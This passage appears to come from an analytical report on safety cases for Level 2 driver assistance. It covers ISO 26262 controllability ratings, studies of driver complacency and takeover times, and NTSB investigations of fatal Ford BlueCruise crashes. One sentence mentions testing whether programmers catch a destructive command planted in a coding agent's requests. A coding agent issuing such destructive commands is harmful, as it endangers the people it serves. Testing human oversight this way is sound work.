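A single failure makes the test much weaker. If 19 out of 20 drivers succeed, the lower bound falls from 86% to about 78%. To show 90% with one failure, the maker needs 46 drivers instead of 29.

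The code's 20-driver test is harder to pass than the 86% figure suggests. A system that 90% of drivers could control would pass only 12% of the time, so a maker that wants to pass at the first attempt needs a system that well over 90% of drivers can control.

But this defence works only if the maker runs the test once. A system that 85% of drivers could control belongs in C3, and has a 4% chance of passing a single test but about an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a similar problem with failure-free test mileage under ISO 21448, where extending a test after a failure increases the chance of wrongly passing the system. A reviewer should therefore ask to see every test the maker ran, including any it repeated after a small design change.

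The arithmetic applies to any pass-or-fail trial of a representative sample. If 20 programmers each catch a destructive command planted among a coding agent's requests, the developer has shown that at least 86% of similar programmers would catch that command in those conditions.

The 299 drivers needed for C1 are too many for most makers, and RESPONSE 3 describes the effort as too high. Makers therefore commonly rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. In the lane-keeping example, C2 would have lowered the requirement only from ASIL D to C. The further reduction to B requires C1, so it would probably depend on expert judgement.

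Those opinions aren't fully consistent. *Deriving a representative variant* notes that ratings vary between analysts and between one analyst's repeated attempts, and gives this as a reason to rate pessimistically. A maker can also check its experts against ordinary drivers. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* describes a study that compared 15 experts' ratings with the judgments of 49 naive subjects in seven partial-automation scenarios. Such a comparison can show whether experts find a situation as critical as drivers do, but agreement wouldn't show that the drivers could avoid a crash.

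### Slow reactions and fast reflexes

In *Agonising over ASILs*, Ellims and Monkhouse describe how they tried to rate controllability for electric motors they were developing to fit inside a car's wheels. If one motor fails, the car pulls to one side, so they needed to know whether drivers could keep it in its lane. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 gave them example tables but little guidance on how to produce evidence for a rating.

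Given the research on braking, Ellims and Monkhouse saw little prospect of justifying any rating better than C3. Drivers' reaction times ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than four. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 10 metres in the shorter time and more than 120 metres in the longer. Some drivers also brake too gently, or even release the pedal.

They then noted that this evidence is biased, because accident records leave out the occasions when a driver braked successfully. They found much better results for steering. Earlier studies had shown that drivers begin to correct an unexpected sideways pull within 180 to 220 milliseconds, much as they do in a gust of wind. Ellims and Monkhouse triggered motor faults in a test car and estimated reaction times for 89 runs. The times were generally consistent with a reflex, at under half a second, and did not differ significantly between small and large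 faults.

The 89 runs alone don't show what percentage of drivers would correct the fault. Repeated runs by one person provide less evidence than the same number of runs by different people, so the maker can't enter the 89 runs in the formula as separate successes. The runs do support the narrower claim that drivers correct this kind of fault quickly and automatically.

Whether the driver has to think makes a large difference. Steering against a pull is automatic because drivers do it all the time, but putting a moving car into neutral takes a conscious decision. One of the two engineers needed at least a second to understand the flashing amber lights of an emergency stop signal the first time they saw one. A driver can also react quickly but wrongly, for example by turning the wheel further when the front tyres lose grip on ice, which makes the skid worse.

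Ellims and Monkhouse therefore suggest that before choosing a rating, a maker should ask whether the driver will notice the fault and through which senses, whether the situation calls for an ordinary or unusual response, and whether the steering or braking people normally apply will be enough. For their own motor, they limited the sideways pull so that a fault would take the car no further than the edge of its lane. This is the soundest way to get a better controllability rating, because the maker makes the fault easier for the driver to handle.

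They also point out that ISO 26262 can give drivers too little credit because it has no concept of partial control. A driver who brakes hard and turns a fatal crash into a minor one still counts as having failed to avoid the harm.

Their answer to the braking research doesn't easily apply to hands-free driving. A driver with both hands on the wheel can feel a pull and resist it at once, but one with folded arms has to reach for the wheel first. A maker that adds a hands-free mode to an existing lane-keeping system therefore needs new evidence, even if the steering motor and its faults are identical.

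### The attentive driver

*On the Application of ISO 26262* explains that controllability is based on an average driver in suitable condition with normal training. This is reasonable for ordinary steering and braking, since drivers have to look at the road most of the time, but less reasonable for a system that steers for them.

The problem is greatest for a C1 rating. Suppose that 10% of drivers are looking away when the lane-keeping system fails. Even if every attentive driver recovers, nine out of ten inattentive drivers would also have to recover for the total to reach 99%. A maker could exclude the inattentive drivers because they aren't in suitable condition, but they would still be on the road. RESPONSE 3 includes foreseeable misuse in the scope of its code, which is a good reason to count inattentive drivers.

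Tests with volunteers can hide this problem. People who know they are in a study, perhaps with an experimenter in the car, are likely to watch the road more closely than they would on an ordinary drive. Even subjects who haven't been told what will go wrong often suspect that something will. If all 20 pass, the 86% figure applies to drivers who are that alert.

The maker also has to assign an ASIL early in development, before it has designed the warning display and other details that affect drivers' reactions, as Van Eikema Hommes points out. Data from an older model help only if the maker can show that the relevant factors are the same. A careful author would treat the first rating as provisional and repeat the assessment with the finished design.

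From Level 3 upwards, where the car watches the road, makers generally stop counting on the driver to prevent harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262* predicts that the controllability rating will rise to C3, because the person in the car may be unable to take control. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) likewise predicts that more automation will raise the ASILs of some systems. ISO 26262 can therefore accommodate a driver who isn't watching, provided the maker acknowledges this.

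The same steering fault could require ASIL D in a Level 3 car but only ASIL B in a Level 2 car, because the Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching. If Level 2 drivers actually watch little more than Level 3 drivers do, the car with the weaker requirement is more dangerous. The hazard in Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-free example received no special requirements for the same reason.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes extending controllability to Level 4 and 5 vehicles, which have no driver to rate, by adding two measures. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback, such as a controlled stop, before a fault causes harm. "Predictability" is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

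Transferability has four classes, T0 to T3, which mirror C0 to C3. A maker would have to base the class on the lower confidence bound of the fallback's success rate, and report the driving conditions, type of fault, time limit, sample size and what counted as a failure. It would also compare the class it designed for with the class its evidence supports. A truck that can pull over safely in principle may not manage it when the hard shoulder is blocked.

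The proposal replaces an assumption about the driver with a claim about the vehicle, which is easier to test. But predictability adds new assumptions about people outside the vehicle. Shinde and colleagues offer both measures as a supplement to the standard and don't set pass marks. They don't address Level 2, but their reporting rule would also be useful there. A maker that had tested 20 drivers would have to report 86% and the test conditions, not just "C2". ISO already lists this part of ISO 26262 for revision.

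### When the system and the driver fail together

A safety case often multiplies the failure probabilities of the system, the driver and the driver monitor. As the low-sun example showed, the result can be far too optimistic if the failures share a cause. Van Eikema Hommes, writing about fault analysis in general, notes that this method requires proof that the failures are independent. The following hypothetical figures assume that an attentive driver always corrects the system's error, and that an inattentive driver does so only if the monitor warns them.

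| | Averages over all driving | Figures at the moment of error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system error | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100,000 miles |
| Driver is inattentive | 10% | 50% |
| Monitor misses the inattention | 20% | 60% |
| **Uncontrolled event** | **Once per 5 million miles** | **Once per 333,000 miles** |

In the first column, the driver is inattentive and the monitor misses it in 2% of cases (10% × 20%), so uncontrolled events occur once every 5 million miles on average (100,000 ÷ 0.02). In the second column, that share is 30%, so uncontrolled events are 15 times as frequent.

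Drivers may be inattentive for 10% of all miles but for half of the miles on long, empty roads at night. If the system makes most of its errors on those roads, and the camera has trouble detecting the driver's eyes in the dark, the average rates of inattention and missed detection are irrelevant to the safety case, even if they are accurate. The safety case needs the probability that the driver is inattentive when the system makes an error, and the probability that the monitor misses the inattention at that moment.

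The averages don't rule out a worse result. The driver is inattentive and undetected for 2% of all miles, and all of the system's errors could fall within those miles, which would mean an uncontrolled event every 100,000 miles. The claimed 5 million miles is 50 times better than this worst case, and all of that improvement depends on assuming that the system's errors and the driver's inattention are independent.

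Making the system more reliable can also make drivers less attentive. Suppose the maker reduces errors to one per million miles, and drivers become inattentive 50% of the time instead of 10% because they almost never see an error. If the monitor still misses 20% of inattention, there is one uncontrolled event per 10 million miles. That is half the rate in the first column, even though the system makes only a tenth as many errors.

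The best evidence would be a record of what the driver and the monitor were doing in the seconds before each error. But at one error per 100,000 miles, a maker would have to drive about 10 million miles to record 100 errors, so researchers often stage errors instead.

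## Testing whether people supervise automation as assumed

A driver supervising a lane-keeping system can look away from the road for ten seconds and usually find that nothing has happened, whereas a driver who is steering would soon leave the lane. For decades, researchers have studied how this affects supervision, first in control rooms and then in cars. A safety case author can use their results to judge whether it is plausible to assume that drivers stay attentive, but few of the studies measure how often ordinary owners fail to supervise.

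### Why monitoring is harder than driving

Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then ask a person to check that the machine is working. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this contradiction in industrial control rooms. She cited vigilance experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms have to do it.

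A road has more to look at than a control panel, so half an hour isn't a fixed limit for drivers. Bainbridge's other arguments apply better to driving. Operators don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. They also lose the detailed picture of current conditions that people build while in control. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver may have to take over within two seconds. Control skills fade without practice, and a takeover often needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

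Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, the tendency to monitor automation too little. They found that it arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A safety case author therefore can't assume that owners will supervise better as they gain experience.

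Experience can even lead drivers to believe, wrongly, that looking away is safe. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, and a driver uses it for 12,000 miles a year. The driver will meet an error about once in eight years. If they are inattentive 10% of the time, and errors are no more likely at those moments, an error will occur while they are inattentive about once in 83 years. Among a million such drivers, however, this would happen about 12,000 times a year.

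Drivers also misjudge what the system is doing. Novakazi (2025) describes "mode confusion", in which a driver believes that a level of automation is off when it is on, or the reverse. Studies have found it especially in cars with several levels. Even a fully alert driver may fail to steer because they wrongly believe the system is steering.

### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the most informative experiment on this problem, run on a test track near Gothenburg with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automation. Each participant supervised an automated car that followed another car at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes, with one planned exception. The car in front then swerved to reveal a stationary obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish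 bag.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Brief request to supervise | Two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | Half an hour of training, with videos of hazards the car can't handle |
| Reminders | None | Watch the road | Watch the road; for half the drivers, also hold the wheel |
| Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Yes | No | No |
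| Result | 6 steered away, only 1 of them before the car braked | 5 hit the obstacle | 16 hit the obstacle |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders in the second experiment eliminated such long lapses but did not prevent collisions. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. All five who hit it in the second experiment had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. In the third, 9 of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without them.

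Many of these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. "I thought the car would steer away from the bag," one said. The drivers in the third experiment had been told in training that the car did not detect objects on the road, but half an hour of smooth driving seems to have outweighed that.

Inattention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. But watching the road wasn't enough. The lane-keeping case assumes that "the driver is watching the road and is ready to steer", and it should also assume that the driver realises the car won't act.

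The second experiment tested that case directly. Halfway through the drive, the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer back, although the car took between 8 and 18 seconds to return by itself. The assumption suggested earlier, that nineteen in twenty drivers steer back within two seconds, would have failed badly. However, there was no other traffic, so some drivers may have seen no reason to correct a harmless drift.

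*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor et al., 2021) analysed video of the same 76 drivers to time each one's reactions. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not make them respond earlier. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. But drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who crashed may have reported more trust to explain why they had hit something.

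If the 76 drivers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would crash would run from about 19% to 39%. At best, about 81% of drivers would avoid the obstacle, which would put a comparable fault in C3, the lowest controllability class, under the percentages in ISO 26262.

These figures don't give a crash rate for public roads. The drivers knew they were in a study and had test staff in the back seat, which probably made them more attentive. They may also have felt safer than they would on a road, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. These effects work in opposite directions, so 28% isn't a reliable minimum or maximum. The experiment does disprove the claim that practically every driver who is watching the road will intervene, and it shows that training and reminders don't reliably fix the problem.

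The study also provides the best evidence that supervision can work. In the second and third experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, and Victor and colleagues report that most of them did so easily. None of the low-trust drivers hit it. A maker that could give all its customers an accurate idea of the system's limits would have a much stronger safety case, but the classroom training did not achieve that.

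### How long drivers take to respond

Safety cases often compare the time a driver needs to take over with the time available. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the warning or hazard until the driver steered, braked or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

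Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |

Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers given more time to take over generally do so more slowly but better. They use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily bad. A fast response can also be dangerous if the driver brakes or swerves too hard.

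Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, so an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't show that a three-second warning is enough. Suppose individual takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 32% of drivers would take longer than three seconds, and about 5% longer than five.

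The real tail of takeover times is probably worse, because the published averages leave out participants who never responded. A driver who slept through a takeover request would be left out for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say that their analysis can't show how likely a crash is or how much time would be safe.

The studies are also a poor match for Level 2. Only 62 of the 520 conditions involved Level 2 systems, and only 34 gave the driver no takeover request. In most conditions the car prompted the driver to act, whereas a Level 2 driver may have to notice the problem alone. An author can use the results to compare designs, for instance to show that drivers respond faster to a sound than to a visual message alone. Predicting how many owners will respond in time would require data on individual drivers, including those who did nothing.

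### Failures without a warning

More recent simulator studies have examined silent failures, in which the system misses a hazard and gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and exposed each to six such failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 failures analysed, about 15%.

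In the researchers' statistical model, which they call exploratory, the odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for those that were initially hidden. A safety case that used the overall 15% for night driving would therefore understate the risk.

The drivers had several advantages over ordinary owners. They had practised one silent failure before the test and then faced six more in a single session. Three-quarters had displays that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go or both. They were aged 23 to 42, and all owned a car with driving automation or said they were familiar with it. An owner who has never seen the system fail might do considerably worse.

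*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty even more clearly. Its 24 participants, recruited from a Dutch university, faced a silent failure in every automated trial and had been told that the system might cause collisions. Each trial covered about 1.4 km, so they met failures more than 100,000 times as often as they would with a system that fails once per 100,000 miles. George and colleagues were studying how drivers experience control, and they caution against generalising from such a narrow group. If a manufacturer used the same design to show that owners supervise well, it would be testing people who expected the system to fail.

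Repeating a failure with the same participants makes such experiments cheaper, but it removes the surprise the experiments are meant to test. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed responded about a second faster the second time. Only each participant's first response is really useful for testing an assumption about drivers who have rarely seen a failure.

Simulator studies can still show how automation changes a driver's behaviour, because researchers can give everyone the same hazard. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared how people reacted to hazards with and without automation. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. Drivers using hands-off Level 2 automation made their first manoeuvre later, with less time left before a collision. This comparison is useful even if nobody would react exactly that fast on a real road,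 because any artificial feature of the simulator affects both groups. The study doesn't show how drivers behave after a month with the system.

### What drivers do over several weeks

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study how drivers supervise automation by lending volunteers cars fitted with cameras. ETSC's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip* describes the first trial, which lasted a month. Ten people drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, and another ten drove a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system could also keep the car in its lane. The Volvo drivers were more likely to take both hands off the wheel or use a phone or the car's controls with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but only in the last two weeks. A trial of two weeks or less would have missed this change.

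In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed 29 Volvo drivers in three groups, over four weeks each. In the second half of the trial, the drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This behaviour increased over the month in two groups and was common from the start in the third.

The third group also had the strongest warnings. A software update had added a picture of hands on a wheel, a change of colour from amber to red, and more urgent sounds. Even so, these drivers spent 22.6% of all their motorway driving time, automated or not, on tasks that used their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone or eating. The other two groups spent 13.4% and 11.8%. This doesn't show that the warnings backfired, because Reagan and colleagues had also changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits,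 and the group contained only nine people, so one or two heavy phone users could have affected the result.

The warnings responded to drivers' hands, not their eyes, so a driver could satisfy them without watching the road. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024) reports that some drivers in IIHS research did other things while obeying the system's attention rules. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge had noted that operators required to keep a log can similarly write down numbers without noticing what they are. A Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reported sometimes forgetting "to do the nudging" of the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. To support the claim that drivers supervise, a maker would need evidence that those who answer reminders promptly also notice hazards.

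Field studies like these give the most realistic evidence of where people look and what they do with their hands. The volunteers knew they were in a study and were driving borrowed cars, which probably made them more careful than owners. Signs of poor supervision are therefore strong evidence against assuming constant attention, while good supervision would have been weaker evidence for it.

But a study of 29 Boston-area volunteers, most of them new to adaptive cruise control and all with at least some college education, can't establish a percentage for all owners. Such small trials also usually record too few system errors to show whether distracted drivers would have recovered in time.

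### Insurance claims and makers' figures

Insurance records cover far more people. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims data from companies that insure 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that among Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, HLDI found 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles when the cars had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It found no further reduction when they also had adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system.

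An earlier, more favourable HLDI bulletin concluded from early evidence that ProPILOT Assist was "preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", perhaps because the system encouraged drivers to use cruise control more. Drivers who use cruise control tend to leave a longer gap to the car in front, which can reduce risk.

The claims data can't settle the question alone because, as the trade magazine *Work Truck* explains, they don't record whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was on. Minor collisions in car parks and city streets could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same Nissan models and some BMWs in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. She concentrated on the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that partial automation might prevent, and found no additional benefit from it.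 IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, like heated seats, and not a safety technology.

She couldn't tell whether the automation was on during a crash either, which limits what can be inferred from her finding. Suppose drivers use a system for a small part of their mileage, where 5% of all crashes would normally happen. If the system halved those crashes, the total would fall by only 2.5%. If poor supervision doubled them, the total would rise by 5%. Random variation could easily hide either change. The finding of no benefit is a good reason not to argue in a safety case that partial automation makes cars safer. It is also mildly reassuring, because disastrous supervision by a large share of drivers would probably have shown up in the claims. But it is weak evidence of how many drivers supervise properly.

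Carmakers have one advantage, because their cars can record whether the system was on. Tesla, for example, has published figures showing that its cars travel further between crashes with Autopilot on than with it off, and much further than the average American car. But drivers use such systems mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

Suppose cars crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, whether or not the automation is on.

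| | Automation on | Automation off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on motorways | 90% | 30% |
| Miles per crash | 3.1 million | 1.3 million |

The automation appears to make driving more than twice as safe, although it has no effect. Comparisons with the national average have further problems. Tesla's cars are newer than most and have more safety equipment, and its owners may differ from other drivers in age and income. The maker and the national authorities may also define a crash differently. Early buyers could skew even a comparison among a maker's own customers, since enthusiasts may know the system's limits better, or trust it more, than people who buy the car second-hand.

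A fair comparison would match the roads, cars and drivers, and would count crashes shortly after the system switched off. If automated driving still had fewer crashes, the result would be strong evidence for a safety case's top claim about the car and driver together. It would be weaker evidence that drivers supervise as assumed, because the crash rate could also be low if drivers rarely had to intervene. A safety case author who relied on this result would need to repeat the comparison whenever the maker extended the system to new roads or changed its software.

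## What crash investigations found when drivers did not supervise

Trials and insurance claims rarely show what a driver was doing in the seconds before a real system error. Crash investigators can sometimes find out, because newer cars record speed, braking and where the driver was looking. The most detailed example is a March 2026 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, when it hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. The cars' recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system before either crash.

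Crash investigations explain how supervision fails, but not how often. Investigators study crashes, so they don't see the drivers who notice a stopped car and steer round it. Two fatal crashes would suggest very poor supervision if BlueCruise had missed 20 stopped cars, but would suggest that nearly all drivers coped if it had missed 20,000. Nobody knows the number, and the NTSB concluded that the national database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. But even one well-documented crash can reveal a defeater that a safety case's author hadn't considered.

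### San Antonio: a driver looking at the navigation screen

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old Ford driver was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Its driver, who died in the crash, had about four times the legal blood alcohol limit, but the NTSB couldn't establish why he had stopped. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had approached the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

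The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for a total of one second. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

BlueCruise's driver monitor gives an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for five straight seconds. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the system slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it. But a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarts the five-second timer. All three of the driver's glances were long enough to restart it, and the monitor classified him as attentive until impact.

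This rule would allow much worse behaviour. A driver could look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat the cycle indefinitely without an alert. The driver would be watching the road only 4% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 530 feet during each look at the screen.

A fifth of a second is also too short to understand an unexpected scene. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief road clips and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. Drivers on a quiet motorway at night also have little reason to expect a stopped car.

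A shorter timer alone wouldn't have caught the driver's last glances. Each lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA recommends for a single glance at an in-car device. The monitor would have had to add up the glances to recognise the pattern. NTSB estimated that the driver spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

The monitor had also alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each time he looked up long enough to end the alert, then went back to the screen. A maker that measured its monitor by how often drivers respond to alerts would have counted both alerts as successes.

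The driver had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The NTSB ruled out inexperience with the vehicle as a factor and attributed his distraction to overreliance on the system. This is consistent with research showing that experience doesn't eliminate complacency.

### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman driving a Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help behind a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. The NTSB estimated the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis.

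The driver monitor recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. A photograph its camera took two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The object was probably a phone, but investigators never gained access to her phone, so they couldn't confirm what she was doing with it.

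In November 2024, investigators tested the monitor in another Mach-E, parked at a Ford site in Michigan. They seated a man in the same position as the driver and asked him to look at several points in turn.

| Where he looked | How the monitor classified his gaze |
|---|---|
| Marker on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Marker just below the windscreen | Instruments, with one mixed result |
| Marker on top of the steering wheel | Instruments |
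| Phone held upright on top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways on top of the wheel | Windscreen |

The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze but can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. A phone held there is in roughly the same direction as the road, so the monitor counts looking at it as looking at the road. The monitor made this mistake with the phone in both positions, though a test with one man in a parked car can't provide an error rate.

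It is less clear that attention alone would have prevented this crash. Another car, a Hyundai Genesis, had swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the Ford arrived and may have hidden them from its driver. With nothing in the way, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds. The NTSB couldn't tell when the Genesis had moved aside, because the recorder kept only the last two seconds before impact.

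A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes about as hard as a dry road allows needs roughly 330 feet to stop from 72 mph, but only 170 feet from 45 mph. If the Genesis had hidden the Elantra until the Ford was 250 feet away, even an attentive driver couldn't have stopped in time from 72 mph, though she might have slowed down or swerved. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin avoiding the cars. A safety case that relies on an attentive driver therefore also has to specify the speed.

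### How the crashes fit the misuse model

In ISO's example of a Level 2 crash, the system makes an error, the driver is inattentive, and the driver monitor fails to detect the inattention in time. All three happened in both Ford crashes.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| System error | Didn't brake for the stopped Honda | Didn't brake for the stopped Elantra |
| Triggering conditions | Stationary vehicle at night, at 75 mph | Stationary vehicle at night, at 72 mph |
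| Indirect misuse | Looking at the navigation screen | Driving drunk and probably using a phone |
| Why the monitor missed it | Brief glances restarted the timer | The phone was in line with the road, and the monitor doesn't detect drunkenness |

The system error was partly a design decision. Above 65 mph, the Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at high speeds and long distances, sensors are more likely to mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles, and that braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind.

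Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that still operates above 65 mph, but Ford does not expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors detected the stopped Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the car needed a 5 to brake.

The Mach-E had performed well in three organisations' tests of emergency braking. But in those tests, the car approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph in the two American programmes and about 50 mph in the European one. The results couldn't show how it would respond when approaching a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, so that part of the safety argument had to depend on the driver.

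The owner's manual didn't mention that cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. In San Antonio, the speed limit was 70 mph on a road that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, so a driver could have obeyed the limit and still relied on a function designed not to respond to a stopped car. In ISO's terms, the system could therefore fail during intended use, without direct misuse.

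In Philadelphia, speeding arguably counts as both direct and indirect misuse. The driver was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, above the speed at which cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles, so she may have helped trigger the system's failure, which would be direct misuse. Her speed also left less time to react and made the impact worse, which is indirect misuse.

The NTSB thinks the driver probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. If so, Ford might argue that she deliberately defeated a safeguard and that its safety case could exclude this as abuse. But people also hold phones at eye level without thinking about a camera, and the monitor would miss them too. Drunk driving is certainly foreseeable, since about 30% of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 occurred in crashes that involved alcohol impairment.

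The driver and sensor failures in these crashes probably weren't independent either. The NTSB cites research showing that drivers may pay less attention when they think the risk is low, and a quiet road at night can seem safe. Darkness and high speed also make stationary vehicles harder for the sensors to identify.

### The design choices that NTSB criticised

NTSB notes that both IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. It also credits Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for using a camera to check where drivers look. It criticises Ford for leaving some protections optional and for building others that didn't adapt to the road.

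Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although the braking came back on the next time they started the car. Neither driver who crashed had switched it off, so this option didn't contribute to the crashes. NTSB objected to the option because switching off the braking removes a layer of protection when drivers may be paying less attention.

Ford's decision not to enforce speed limits mattered more. Ford had a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but BlueCruise didn't require drivers to use it, and they could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The Philadelphia car was travelling 27 mph over the limit, so NTSB inferred that this function was off. Even if on, it would have let the car approach the stopped vehicles at 65 mph. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise could operate at up to 113 mph. NTSB called that speed "clearly excessive",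 although it played no part in either crash.

BlueCruise also allowed hands-free driving through roadworks. Closed or narrowed lanes typically disable it, but the lanes in Philadelphia were 11 feet wide, which met Ford's requirements. The reduced speed limit had no effect on the system, and the monitor didn't become stricter.

With these choices, which can look like convenience settings, Ford assumed that drivers would leave emergency braking on, choose a speed the sensors could cope with, and recognise when roadworks made hands-free driving unwise. The NTSB concluded that expecting drivers to understand the system's limits while judging the risks of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy".

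### The earlier Autopilot crashes

NTSB had been investigating similar crashes since 2016. Its four main earlier cases all involved Tesla's Autopilot, another Level 2 system.

| Crash | What the Tesla hit | Evidence of poor supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A truck | The car detected force on the steering wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A stationary fire engine | The driver didn't respond to an obvious hazard |
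| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A crash barrier | The driver was playing a game on his phone |
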